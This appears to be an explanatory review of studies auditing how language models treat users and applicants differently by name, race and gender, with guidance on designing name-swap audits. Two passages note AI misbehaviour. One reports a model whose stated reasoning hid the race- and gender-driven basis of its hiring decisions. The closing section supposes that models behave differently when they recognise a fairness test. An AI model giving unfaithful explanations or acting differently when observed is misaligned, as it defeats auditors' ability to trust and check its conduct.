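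The differences between names may be small partly because the models often didn't infer race from them. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 about the user's race and allowed "unknown" as an answer, it identified 99.3% of users with an explicit Black label as Black, but only 8.6% to 35.6% of users with Black names, depending on the list of names. For Llama, the range for names was 4.7% to 11.2%. Equal answers for Tyrone and a typically White name are therefore weak evidence about how a model would treat a user it did identify as Black.

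In the salary results, GPT-5.2 recommended about $1,239 more for the same question when it inferred that the user was Black than when it inferred that the user was White, after accounting for the race that the cue signalled and the complexity of the text. The signalled race had no significant effect of its own. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that inferred race affects the answer and that many names fail to trigger the inference.

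Dialect can affect a model's answers even when the model doesn't infer the user's race. OLMo2 never identified users as Black from dialect, yet dialect produced larger racial differences in its answers (4% to 8%) than in the other two models' answers. The model may have responded to the grammar itself. This would not be racial stereotyping as defined above, since the model hadn't inferred a race, but many Black users could still get different advice, and a name-swap audit would miss it.

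### A parallel study and the role of topic

Weeber and colleagues tested seven models with names, explicit statements and earlier conversations, and collected 10.5 million responses. They report correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues, but they correlated raw answers rather than shifts from a baseline, so their results don't necessarily contradict Tonneau and colleagues' average of 0.66. A model will recommend a higher salary for a software engineer than for a cashier whatever the cue, so correlations between raw answers are high even if the cues have quite different effects. The correlations for salaries were all above 0.98.

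The two studies' findings on differences between groups are consistent. Weeber and colleagues looked at 24 combinations of a task with age, gender or race. When the name appeared in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message), answers differed significantly between groups in only one combination, which could easily be due to chance. When users stated their group in their own message, answers differed in 20. Human conversation histories produced differences in nine.

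Weeber and colleagues suggest that when a user states their identity, a model takes this as a sign that the user wants it taken into account. People rarely announce their race before asking about a salary, so tests that state the user's identity may overstate how much identity affects the advice ordinary users get. Tests with names are closer to ordinary use, at least for chatbots that store them. But nearly all of these tests allowed only short answers, and Eloundou and colleagues found the most harmful stereotypes in open-ended writing. Weeber and colleagues' one open-ended task showed few differences, but they measured only the text's political stance, not how it portrayed people.

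Earlier conversations can also affect advice for reasons unrelated to the user's group. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) added advice questions to real conversations with people who had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics. Where groups received significantly different salary recommendations, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. Recommendations differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice much better than the user's group did. Groups differ somewhat in the topics they discuss, so a model that responds only to topics can still give them different advice. Hiding the user's name would not prevent this.

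## Evidence from decisions about named people

People also use language models to judge others. A recruiter might ask a model to assess a stranger's résumé, or a buyer might ask what to offer a stranger for a car. The person being judged usually can't see or correct what the model inferred. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) report in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims over its AI screening of job applicants. The plaintiffs allege that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

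Audits of these judgements contradict one another. In some, White men fare best and Black women worst, while in others the models favour Black women. Much of the disagreement arises because the audits tested different models on different tasks.

### When the model knows little besides the name

In *What's in a Name?*, first circulated in 2024, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) used 42 prompt templates to ask for advice about a named person. Their main model was a 2023 version of GPT-4. Every answer was a number: how much to offer for the person's bicycle, car or house; how likely the person was to win a chess match or an election; how early a sports team would draft them; or what starting salary to offer them. They used the 40 names whose race Gaddis's survey respondents had recognised most reliably, and ran each combination of name and template 100 times, for 168,000 answers.

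When the prompt gave only the seller's name, GPT-4 suggested a much lower opening offer for a bicycle or car if the name sounded Black. It also suggested lower offers to women than to men. Across the scenarios, names associated with Black women received the least favorable outputs. The one consistent exception was basketball, where GPT-4 predicted that teams would draft players with Black-sounding names earlier. Five other models showed broadly the same pattern.

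Describing the item or person in more detail had mixed effects. It shrank the gaps for cars and bicycles but created a racial gap for houses, where GPT-4's explanations sometimes included the assumption that the White seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. Adding a relevant number to the prompt removed the gaps in most scenarios. When the prompt gave a car's listed value of $15,000, the suggested offers were nearly identical for all groups.

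A pilot experiment on pain care suggests why numbers have this effect. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, asked four models to assess how much pain a patient was in, and at first included the patient's own rating, such as 9 out of 10. Two models returned the patient's number every time, and the other two did so in 83% and 61% of answers. When a model copies a number, it makes no judgement that a name could influence. Anchors are therefore a limited remedy, because someone must already have a good number. In Salinas and colleagues' hiring scenario, the number was the applicant's previous salary. A model that relies on it may treat two names alike and still carry an earlier employer's discrimination into the new job.

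Even a few words about a person can change which group does better. In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) asked five models to write emails telling job applicants the outcome of their applications. The prompts did not specify the outcome, so the models had to choose whether to accept or reject each applicant. The researchers combined 300 first names with 820 templates, which varied the job, the wording and the applicant's stated qualifications, and collected over two million emails.

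Acceptance rates differed between the most and least favoured groups by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model. White applicants tended to do better than Hispanic ones. Hispanic men had the lowest rate in three of the five models, but in Mistral 7B, a small French model, White women did slightly worse than Hispanic men.

These averages combine templates with very different results. When the prompt called the applicant "highly qualified", Mistral accepted 98% to 99% of every group. When it called the applicant "somewhat qualified", Mistral accepted 53% of White men but only 43% of White women. When it didn't mention qualifications, White women were slightly ahead. For Mistral, the name mattered most in borderline cases, where a small preference can change the outcome. In the smallest version of Llama 2, by contrast, the differences were widest when the prompt gave no qualifications.

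### When the model selects applicants

Audits of the same version of a model can disagree. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé-screening studies of the same release of ChatGPT 3.5. One found extensive gender and racial bias. The other found neither, but did find discrimination by pregnancy status and political affiliation. Differences in the design of the audits must explain at least part of the disagreement.

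An important design choice is whether the model assesses applicants separately or chooses one of them. In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 lists of eight first names, one for each combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. The prompt said the candidates had similar education and experience and asked the model to choose one for a given job. GPT-3.5 chose white women more often than any other group in 28 of 40 occupations, and Llama 3 did so in 26. Since the candidates differed only in their names, these results show a preference, but they don't show whether it would outweigh a real difference in experience.

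In 2025, Jiafu An and colleagues, a different team from the one that studied hiring emails, ran a larger audit. Models scored about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned characteristics. According to Keita and colleagues, women received higher scores and Black men lower ones. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash and favoured Black women. This is almost the reverse of Salinas and colleagues' result, in which Black women did worst. It also shows why an audit should report results for each combination of race and gender. If a model raises the scores of Black women and lowers those of Black men by the same amount, an average over both genders shows no racial gap.

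Gao and colleagues tested whether the direction of bias depends on a model's age. They copied the design of Kline and colleagues' audit of large employers, with 14 models in place of the employers. The two applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in first name and surname. For each of 24,024 pairs, the model saw the title, firm and location of a real job advertisement and answered "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone interview. They used similar pairs to test for gender bias.

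The table shows the gaps in percentage points for five of the models. A positive number means the model favoured White or male names, and a negative number means it favoured Black or female names.

| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

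GPT-3.5, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured White names. All 13 models from 2024 or later leaned towards Black names, and the gap was statistically significant in seven, borderline in two and indistinguishable from zero in four. Ten of the 12 newer models with gender results favoured women, by as much as 5.8 points in Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant race or gender gap.

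The pattern among newer models is convincing because it covers eight developers. The claim that bias reversed between generations is weaker because it rests on a single earlier model. Factors other than age also matter. Of two Llama models released four months apart in 2024, the smaller favoured Black names by 3.0 points and the larger by a negligible 0.2.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on matched Japanese résumés with male or female names. These models, too, scored résumés with female names slightly higher on average. The preference was strongest in GPT-4o, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and was not significant in Llama 3.3 70B.

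### When the prompt resembles a real vacancy

Most of these prompts contain much less information than an employer would provide. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested the effect of adding the missing details. They took 111 real résumés for information technology jobs, changed the names and pronouns, and had models decide whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions not to discriminate, two of which included an explicit warning against favouring disadvantaged groups as well as against harming them.

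In the simplest version, the instructions seemed to work, and the gaps were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added the name of a company such as Meta, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Given those details and asked for a yes-or-no answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. The largest gaps in interview rates reached 12 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

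Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap in the Meta test. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (For that test Karvonen and Marks used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.)

The gaps were about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted Meta's statements about diversity, and they also appeared with material from General Motors and Palantir. This suggests that Meta's statements did not cause the preference.

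Another possible cause is that the detailed prompts made the models stricter. In the simple setting, Mistral accepted 87% of applicants, so few decisions were close. With the company details, it accepted 40%. Neumark's model of employers provides a way to estimate how much this matters. Suppose Mistral at first accepts 86% of White applicants and 88% of Black applicants. In Neumark's model, with equal spreads of hidden quality, this corresponds to a preference of

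Φ⁻¹(0.88) − Φ⁻¹(0.86) ≈ 0.09

standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into a distance from the threshold. When the acceptance rate is about 40%, the same preference produces a gap of just under 4 points. Greater strictness could therefore roughly double the gap, but that would not bring it to 11. The company details seem to have strengthened the preference itself.

The models' written reasoning showed none of this. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for references to race or gender, and also had GPT-4o review them, but found none. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a test where it selected Black and female applicants for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often than white and male applicants. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

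In one of these cases, Claude accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé. Both had worked mainly for the government and the military. Claude described Williams's skills as transferable to the private sector, but counted the same background against Baker. A manager who read only one of the explanations would have no reason to suspect bias, so comparing a model's decisions is a better way to detect it than reading the model's reasoning.

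Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias from inside the four open models, whose activations they could change. Using a separate set of artificial examples, they calculated a direction in the activations that distinguishes Black from White people and another that distinguishes women from men. They then changed the activations h at every layer and token to

h′ = h − Σ (h · u − b)u

where the sum covers the two directions. Each direction u has length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it. The formula moves every applicant to roughly the same neutral position, whichever group the name suggests.

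This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1 point. It also worked on résumés without names, in which Karvonen and Marks signalled race by membership of an alumni network. Before the change, the models favoured applicants linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. Directions that reflected only the spelling of certain names could not have corrected this preference, so the result is good evidence that the models' representation of race, or something closely tied to it, caused the gaps. The result is also more encouraging than Nguyen and Tan's, whose similar correction often failed when the prompt changed.

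The method had side effects in some models. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point in two of the four models, but by 3.7 points in Gemma 3 12B. Gemma's acceptance rate in the realistic setting also rose from 54% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain a 13-point rise. Raising the less favoured group's acceptance rate to match the other's would have increased the average by only 6 points, even if the gap had been 12 points. The intervention must also have made Gemma more lenient. The method requires access to a model's activations, so an employer who uses a commercial model through its developer's website or interface can't apply it.

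### When the answer is a salary

A model may pick women more often than men for jobs and still recommend lower salaries for them. Nghiem and colleagues found both patterns in GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. When choosing among names, the models picked women more often than men in at least 22 of the 30 occupations that could be compared with US labour statistics. But when they recommended salaries for people with identical biographies, they generally offered women less, by up to 1.8% on average, though rappers were an exception in both models. Recommended salaries differed by up to 5% between combinations of race and gender.

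Adding a biography to a prompt that gave only a name and an occupation reduced the average gender gap from 3.75% to 1.17% in Llama 3 and from 1.13% to 0.73% in GPT-3.5. These averages cover only occupations with a significant gap. When the prompt had no biography, Llama 3's offers to surgeons with White men's names were 13% above the overall average for surgeons, and its offers to those with Black women's names were 10% below it.

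Keita and colleagues found a more uniform pattern in the study that compared Emily Walker with Ryan Allen. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models then estimated salaries, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert with fairness training. The male versions received higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. Male versions had higher estimates in every racial group. Racial gaps were much less consistent. In the ordinary recruiter role, 19 of 30 comparisons were significant for GPT-3.5 and none were for Llama.

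Keita and colleagues took 300 résumés and paired each set of descriptive phrases with both a male and a female header (the name, honorific and pronouns) to separate the effects of the phrases and the header. The table shows the percentage by which each change raised the ordinary recruiter's salary estimate.

| Model | Male name, honorific and pronouns | Male-coded descriptions | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
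| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 (not significant) | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek | 1.47 | 1.03 | 2.50 |
| Llama | 1.33 | 2.34 | 3.67 |
| Mistral | 1.19 | 2.48 | 3.67 |

The header explains 59% of the combined gap in DeepSeek, 36% in Llama and 32% in Mistral. These shares are imprecise because they come from only 300 résumés. For the senior HR expert, the header had a significant effect only in Llama, while the descriptions mattered in all four models. In GPT-4o-mini, the model in the Emily and Ryan example, there is no good evidence that the header raised the man's estimate in either role. The male versions' $899 average advantage in that model seems to come mostly from the descriptions.

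The descriptions may partly reflect gender stereotypes, but a phrase such as "business leader" can also indicate experience that an employer would pay for. The header effect is therefore the only clear evidence of unequal treatment by gender, though it may not come from the name alone.

Keita and colleagues repeated the request but told the models to estimate the salary from the name only, although the models still received the whole résumé. The male premium grew in eight of the ten combinations. The instruction may have encouraged the models to use the name, so the experiment tests what they associate with gender more than how they normally behave.

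The models in this study are old. GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B date from 2023, and the other three are from model families released in 2024. The experiment with headers and descriptions covers only four models because OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 by then. Newer models may have a smaller salary gap, but Gao and colleagues tested interview decisions, not pay, so their results don't show this.

### Lending and medicine

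Outside employment, recent audits have mostly found small differences or none. In Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage experiment, Gemma 3 approved applicants with Black and White names at nearly the same rate. Young and Matthews mention a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran of hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between names remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

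In the United States, patients from racial and ethnic minorities receive less pain treatment than White patients, a well-documented disparity that a model could copy. Young and Matthews tested whether models do. In their first study, four small open models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller in six cases of acute pain, such as a broken leg or a migraine. The second study added 50 cases written by a clinician and tested 17 models, some with several settings, for a total of 24 configurations. The prompt either stated the patient's race and sex or gave only a name, though in the 50 clinician-written cases the pronouns also indicated sex.

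Young and Matthews compared each kind of patient with a White man who had the same symptoms. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the second study was significant after correction for the number of tests. When they corrected within each configuration separately, which is less strict, six differences remained. All six were higher pain ratings or more opioid offers for Black patients, and all occurred when the prompt stated the patient's race, not when it gave a name.

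The study offers positive evidence that pain ratings were nearly equal, beyond failing to find a significant difference. Young and Matthews used an equivalence test, which checks whether the uncertainty around an estimated difference lies entirely within a chosen margin. On the clinician-written cases, 237 of 238 differences passed this test with a margin of a quarter of a point on the 10-point scale.

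The evidence on opioids is much weaker. The first study had only six cases and could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended a strong opioid. The second study used 50 cases and was more precise, but a margin wide enough to cover every comparison was still about 16 points, both for offering an opioid and for choosing the high dose. If a model offered an opioid to White men in 80% of cases, a 16-point difference would mean offering it to another group in 64%. Most comparisons were far more precise, and about 70% of the differences in offers were equivalent to zero within 5 points. But the study can't rule out a medically important difference in at least some models.

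In nine of the 17 configurations that answered the clinician-written cases, the model offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time, so it could not have offered one much more often to other patients. The choice of model affected the answers far more than the patient's identity did. The share of answers that gave the White male patient the high dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations.

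### Explaining the contradictions

Differences between older and newer models probably explain part of the conflict, especially over race in hiring. The studies that found an advantage for White names mostly used models from 2023 and early 2024, while studies of later models by Karvonen and Marks and by Gao and colleagues found the opposite. But model age can't explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men in Gao and colleagues' interview decisions, yet chose women more often from Nghiem and colleagues' lists. The difference in task is a likely reason, although the exact model versions and names may also have mattered.

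A yes-or-no answer can hide a small preference that would show up in a salary estimate or a score. In *Uncovering Name-Based Biases in Large Language Models Through Simulated Trust Game*, Wei, Carvalho and Stamper (2024) asked models to predict how much money one person, such as Ms. Lopez, would entrust to another, such as Mr. Tsosie. They avoided the problem by averaging all the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. Instruction-tuned models refused to infer anyone's race from a name, but their predictions still varied with the names.

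Second, a model asked to estimate a salary may be predicting what employers pay, and women earn less on average. Choosing whom to interview requires the model to make a decision, and its training may have led it to associate such decisions with fairness. That would explain why the same models chose women more often but suggested paying them less. None of these studies tests this explanation directly.

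Context can weaken or strengthen the influence of a name. A relevant number or a full biography usually weakens it, because it gives the model better information. A description of the employer provides no information about the applicant, and in Karvonen and Marks's tests it strengthened the name's influence. GPT-5.4 mini's equal treatment in Gao and colleagues' audit may therefore not hold with more realistic prompts. The audit's prompts named the firm but didn't describe its culture or limit the number of interviews, and several models that treated applicants equally in Karvonen and Marks's simple test did not do so in their realistic one.

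The reversal in hiring most likely comes from overcorrection during training. Developers train models to avoid prejudice against women and minorities, and the models may learn to favour these groups instead of ignoring group membership. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested this by comparing ten models before and after post-training, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and human preferences. Each model evaluated job candidates whose profiles stated their race, gender and qualifications. Before post-training, the models selected women about 3% more often than equally qualified men, and afterwards about 13% more often. The advantage of Black candidates over White ones grew from about 2% to 10%.

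This is strong evidence that post-training enlarges the preference, because each comparison uses the same model before and after. It is less certain that the training specifically teaches favouritism. Before post-training, the models hardly responded to candidates' qualifications either. Post-training multiplied the weight they gave to qualifications by roughly 3.4 to 4.5, and the weight they gave to being female or Black by about 5. So the models became more responsive to nearly everything in the profile, and the increase was only somewhat larger for race and gender.

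Wang and colleagues also stated each candidate's group explicitly. This may trigger a correction for bias that a name does not, as possibly happened in Nguyen and Tan's admissions experiment. The Black patients who received higher pain ratings in Young and Matthews' study also had their race stated. But Karvonen and Marks found the reversed bias with names, so overcorrection doesn't require an explicit label. The model may only need to infer the group with enough confidence.

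A preference for Black or female applicants is still unequal treatment, even if developers produced it while trying to prevent discrimination. It would also be an unreliable way to offset the bias of human employers who favour White names, because it can disappear or grow when an employer adds a paragraph about company culture, and it did not prevent lower salary estimates for women. An employer who wants to offset past discrimination would do better to adopt a deliberate policy than to depend on a side effect of training.

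There is much less evidence about the newest models. Young and Matthews ran their tests in November 2026 and included Beam, a large open model released the month before. Beam gave Black women higher pain ratings than White men when the prompt stated their race, but showed no significant difference when the prompt used names instead. In hiring, the most recent model in Gao and colleagues' audit dates from April 2026, and several of the commercial models they tested are small, inexpensive versions. The fairness evaluation in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 covers how the model treats its users. A model could treat Emily and Ryan equally when they ask for advice and still assess their résumés differently for a recruiter.

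## Choosing the names and the question in a name-swap audit

Auditors of hiring models have reached opposite conclusions partly because they used different names and asked different questions. Both choices should follow from the claim the auditor wants to make.

The narrowest claim is about particular names, for example that a model suggests a lower salary for Lakisha Washington than for Emily Walsh. Two names and one résumé are enough to test this, if the auditor repeats the request often enough to rule out random variation. But more repetitions would reveal little about how the model treats Black women in general, because it may be reacting to something peculiar to "Lakisha". To test a claim about a group, the auditor needs a sample of names from each group and a sample of résumés.

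To support a claim about a deployed system, such as an employer's screening tool, an audit needs to use that tool's own prompt, model and settings, and applications like the ones it receives. Young and Matthews recommend testing each configuration that will be used, because the same model's medical decisions changed much more with its settings than with the patient's identity.

Such a claim should also be dated, because models change and are withdrawn. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed in gender, origin and university, and repeated the audit over 13 months. Of the four models tested in September 2025, two had been retired a year later and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini used. The fourth kept its name, but its preference for graduates of elite universities had shrunk to about four-fifths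 of its original size. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, so an audit can still be legally valid when the model it tested is no longer available.

### Sampling and balancing names

The safest source of names is a list that researchers have tested on people, such as Elder and Hayes's database. Young and Matthews used two names per group for their own six medical cases. They took the White and Black names from earlier experiments but chose the Hispanic and Asian ones themselves, without checking how people perceive them. For the 50 clinician-written cases, they used ten names per group from Tzioumis's mortgage data, so those results depend much less on any one name.

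The number of names needed depends on how much a model's answers vary between names from the same group. Tonneau and colleagues used 50 names for each combination of race and gender, and three different lists gave nearly identical results. With fewer names, an auditor can drop each one in turn and recalculate the gap between groups. If the gap disappears when one name, such as Lakisha, is dropped, the audit supports a claim only about that name.

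In the United States, first names signal gender and help distinguish Black from White people, while surnames better identify Hispanic and Asian people. Comparing Emily Jackson with Lakisha Jackson isolates the effect of the first name, since Jackson is common among both Black and White Americans. Comparing Emily Walsh with Lakisha Washington gives a stronger racial signal, but the surnames add their own associations. Pairing each first name with several surnames prevents one unusual combination from determining the result.

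The lists should also match, where possible, on other characteristics associated with the names, including age and popularity, which Bhetwal and colleagues found to affect models' choices. In Kong's set of 60 names, most of the names that the tokenizer split into several pieces were Asian, Black or Hispanic. An auditor who can't match the lists on token count can at least include both whole and split names in every group. Whether to match on class too depends on whether the auditor counts assumptions about class as part of the racial effect.

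Control swaps show how much of a difference is specific to the group.

| Change to the prompt | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| Emily Walsh to Lakisha Washington | The effect of race and everything else that differs between the names |
| Emily Walsh to Allison Baker | Sensitivity to a change of name within one group |
| Emily Walsh to an invented name | Sensitivity to an unfamiliar name |
| One hobby to another | Sensitivity to an irrelevant detail |
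| No change | The noise floor |

These controls matter because some models can be as sensitive to non-demographic changes as to demographic ones. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this in models that retrieve résumés for a job advertisement.

The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. Suppose replacing Emily with Lakisha changes 8% of a model's decisions, and replacing Emily with Allison changes 7%. Most of the 8% is probably due to the model's sensitivity to any change of name. But if nearly all the changes in the first swap go against Lakisha, and those in the second go both ways, the model may still be biased. An invented name is a less clean control than Allison, because a model may take it for a foreign name.

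The auditor should also check, in a separate conversation, which group the tested model infers from each name. If the model doesn't infer a group from the names, equal treatment of them is weak evidence that it treats the groups equally.

### Names outside the United States

American name lists and racial categories don't transfer to most other countries. An auditor elsewhere has to find out which groups face discrimination locally, and then which names local people associate with those groups. A country may need several lists if naming customs differ between its regions.

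The structure of names can also restrict what an auditor can swap. Gautam and colleagues mention that Icelanders still use patronymics such as Gunnarsdóttir ("Gunnar's daughter"). Changing only the first name to a man's would produce a name that an Icelandic man is unlikely to have. They also note that many Chinese people use Western names at work, so an audit with only Chinese given names would leave out many Chinese applicants.

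Sometimes other cues matter more than the name. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) studied hiring in Singapore using résumés without names, because employers often remove them. They made 4,000 versions of 100 résumés by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men and women. The 18 models tested tended to favour the versions that suggested Chinese and Caucasian men.

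Languages revealed ethnicity almost completely. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 at identifying ethnicity with all the cues and 0.13 with none. Restoring every cue except languages barely raised the score. Tan and colleagues excluded jobs that required a particular language, but Mandarin may still be useful in a job that doesn't require it, so the preference isn't purely evidence of ethnic bias.

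### Rating, deciding and ranking

An instrument effect is a difference in results caused by how the auditor asks the question rather than by the group the name signals. A yes-or-no question can produce one because it turns a continuous preference into one of two answers. Suppose the software always picks the more likely answer. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 51% for Emily and 49% for Lakisha, Emily gets every interview and Lakisha gets none. If the probabilities are 90% and 70%, both get every interview, even though the gap is ten times as large.

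In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) tested which pronoun a model associates with a physical trait, measuring bias both by counting the words the model chose and by using its probabilities. Counting words often made the bias look larger. Auditors who can see the probabilities should therefore record them. A rating is the next best option, though a five-point scale can still hide small preferences.

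Asking a model to compare people side by side may reveal preferences that separate ratings don't. Rozado (2026) describes a study in which models chose candidates with female names more often when they compared two résumés, but treated female and male names almost equally when they assessed each résumé alone. An audit of a deployed tool should use the same format as the tool, while a claim about a model in general needs tests in several formats.

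Asking for reasoning or adding context can also change an audit's results. Tan and colleagues found that asking for a short explanation before the verdict did not reliably make models fairer and sometimes increased disparities. Asking for reasoning also makes the prompt longer, which could affect the answer, so Morla and colleagues included a control instruction of the same length that didn't ask for reasoning. Prompts without context are useful for isolating the effect of a name, but Karvonen and Marks' results with company descriptions show that such prompts are a poor basis for approving a real hiring tool.

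### Lukk's reversal

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) tested whether changing only the question can change the direction of bias. Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on GoFundMe fundraisers, and added names that signalled four racial groups and two genders. Fourteen models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals in one prompt, or divided $10,000 among them.

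In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In the rankings, the gap reversed for Asian claimants, who came 0.067 positions below White claimants, a small difference equal to losing one place in every 15 rankings. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 positions below White claimants, which could be due to chance, and there was no clear difference for Black claimants.

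The age of the models seems a better explanation for the disagreement among earlier audits than choices like these, which Lukk suggests are the cause. The four audits on Lukk's list that found bias against women or minorities all assessed one person at a time, the format in which Lukk's models favoured minorities.

How the models divided money depended on how obvious the comparison was. In what Lukk calls transparent prompts, where the appeals were identical except for the names, the median model split the money equally every time the prompt was about race. In disguised prompts, where the appeals also described different situations, it did so in only 2%. The average gap between White and other claimants rose from $36 to $121, which is about 5% of an equal share among four people.

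Lukk concludes that transparent tests understate bias. They probably do, but some of the increase in measured bias may be noise. The averages ignore the direction of each model's gap, so random differences can only raise them. Equal splits contain no such differences.

### Vohra and Ravikiran's test

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took 12 applications per domain from Morla and colleagues' benchmark and combined each with the 40 full names Lukk used, five for each combination of race and gender. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four applications with ties allowed.

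Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons. In each domain and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White applicants, and women with men. None of the differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The table shows the differences between Black and White applicants in hiring. Positive numbers favour Black applicants.

| Question | Difference | 95% interval |
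| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Yes or no | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Ranking four applications | +0.03 positions | −0.15 to +0.20 |
| Ranking, with the later extension | +0.008 positions | −0.044 to +0.060 |

The rating result is close to null, but a small preference for Black names is plausible. The difference is in the same direction as Lukk's and about half as large, four of the five models show it, and lending has a similar difference of 0.045 points. The preference may depend on the models answering without reasoning, because when Vohra and Ravikiran turned reasoning on in two of the models, the average preference in those two fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

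Finding no difference means little unless the test could have found one. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore planted artificial disparities of known size in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them.

| Planted disparity | Estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

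The analysis reliably detected the two larger disparities but not the two smaller ones, which are closer to the size of Lukk's effects.

Their stronger evidence comes from equivalence tests, for which they used Lukk's results as margins (0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings). In hiring, they bounded the rating difference at 0.084 points, just inside the margin. The first set of hiring rankings was too small for a useful bound, so they wrote 600 more hiring ranking prompts and sent each to all five models, which lowered the bound to 0.052 positions. They disclose that they decided to add these prompts after seeing the first result. For rankings in the other two domains, they could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so a penalty as large as Lukk's remains possible in both.

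Lukk had found the ranking penalty for Asian claimants, but the main test also concerned Black applicants. For Asian applicants in hiring, the estimated change between rating and ranking was close to zero, but its interval (−0.29 to +0.24 standard deviations) was too wide to rule out a reversal as small as Lukk's.

Vohra and Ravikiran also acknowledge that they allowed ties, while Lukk asked models to rank the appeals, so the reversal may come partly from forcing a model to choose. When they gave Lukk's original appeals to their own five models, both effects pointed in the same direction as Lukk's, but neither was statistically significant. Their study had only 12 applications per domain, used names as the only cue, and didn't check whether the models inferred race from them. It is good evidence that any reversal in hiring is small for Black applicants, but it doesn't show that Lukk was wrong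 about charitable aid.

The order of the applications mattered about as much as the names. The first-listed applicant gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference. We can't tell from the data which effect is larger. If an auditor always listed Emily before Lakisha, the advantage of coming first would look like racial bias, so each group should appear in each position equally often.

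A mistake in one of their side experiments shows why names and applications also need to be balanced against each other. With one reworded instruction, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than White applicants. The schedule had accidentally given Black names to weaker applications. Under the original instruction, those applications averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the ones with White names. Once the comparison used the same applications for both groups, the effect of the wording shrank to −0.01.

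### When the model recognises a fairness test

Four identical applications under four names are obviously a test of discrimination. Models' training text contains many descriptions of such tests, and developers train models to treat people equally when race or gender is plainly at issue. A model may therefore respond more fairly to the test than to an ordinary batch of applicants. It could also behave worse if it infers that its answers won't affect anyone.

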